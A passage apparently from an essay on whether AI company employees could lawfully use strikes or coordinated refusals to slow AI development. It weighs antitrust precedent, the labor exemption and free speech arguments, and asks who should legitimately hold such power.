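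But Altman would want that assurance, because Alexander's plan appeals most to executives when each knows the other company is bound. The more openly they rely on this, the more the unions look like messengers between competitors. Alexander concedes that his example may be close to the legal limit, particularly if the two chief executives tacitly approve.

*FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990) shows what can happen without the exemption. In 1983 about 100 private lawyers in Washington, D.C., who regularly defended poor people at public expense, refused new cases until the city raised their fees. The city gave in within about two weeks. The Supreme Court ruled that the lawyers had illegally fixed prices, even though better pay might have meant better lawyers for their clients. The lawyers ran their own practices, so they couldn't rely on the exemption. Employees can, so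 AI companies' own researchers are in a better position. Data annotators who work as independent contractors may not be, although in 2022 a federal appeals court protected a strike by jockeys who were contractors.

The lawyers also argued that their boycott was political speech. In 1982 the Court had protected a civil rights boycott of white merchants in Mississippi, but it distinguished the lawyers because they wanted more money for themselves. AI staff would therefore have a better free speech argument if they weren't acting out of self-interest, even though self-interest is what makes their labour exemption safest. A demand about the design of a model fits neither argument well. It is hard to call the design a working condition, and the dockworkers who refused Soviet cargo found that a political motive doesn't excuse an otherwise illegal union boycott.

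Two unions that each negotiated over the staffing of safety teams, or the right to refuse certain work, would probably be acting lawfully. The measure that would slow AI development, a coordinated limit on what both companies build, is also the one a court is most likely to strike down.

### Who should hold this power

Even a lawful stoppage might be a bad way to decide how fast AI should develop. Nobody elected OpenAI's researchers, Nvidia's directors or Anthropic's shareholders. The researchers are few, very well paid and unusual in their opinions, but a stoppage would affect everyone, including patients who might have benefited from faster medical research.

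The usual answer is that nobody elected the developers either. If employees gave up their leverage, the decisions would stay with a handful of founders and executives rather than pass to voters, and several of those founders and executives can outvote all their other shareholders. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks whether the industry should be allowed to police itself and points out that Amodei's company is currently winning the race he wants to slow.

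That answer shows that employees' power is no worse than their employers', but not that employees will use it well. In 2023 OpenAI's staff used their leverage to defeat a board that had a legal duty to put its mission before profit. If employees have the power to stop a dangerous model, they could also use that power to get rid of a safety rule.

What the group refuses to do also matters. A researcher who won't build something is deciding how to use her own time, and most people think she is entitled to do that. If ASML stopped selling its machines, it would be deciding for every country whether to have more advanced chips. A choice with such large effects on people who have no say in it needs much more public authority.

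Supporters and opponents of slowing AI development can both claim some democratic support. 80,000 Hours reports that two-thirds of Americans think AI is moving too fast, but the elected president has called fears of an AI catastrophe a hoax. Employees who slowed a developer down would go against the government's wishes but would not necessarily break any law, since no US law requires a company to train its next model quickly.

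Some demands leave the final decision to people who are more accountable than staff. If a strike threat gets a company to publish its safety tests or admit outside evaluators, legislators learn more and can still decide to do nothing. It is harder to justify giving staff a permanent veto, for much the same reason that it is hard to justify giving the chief executive one.
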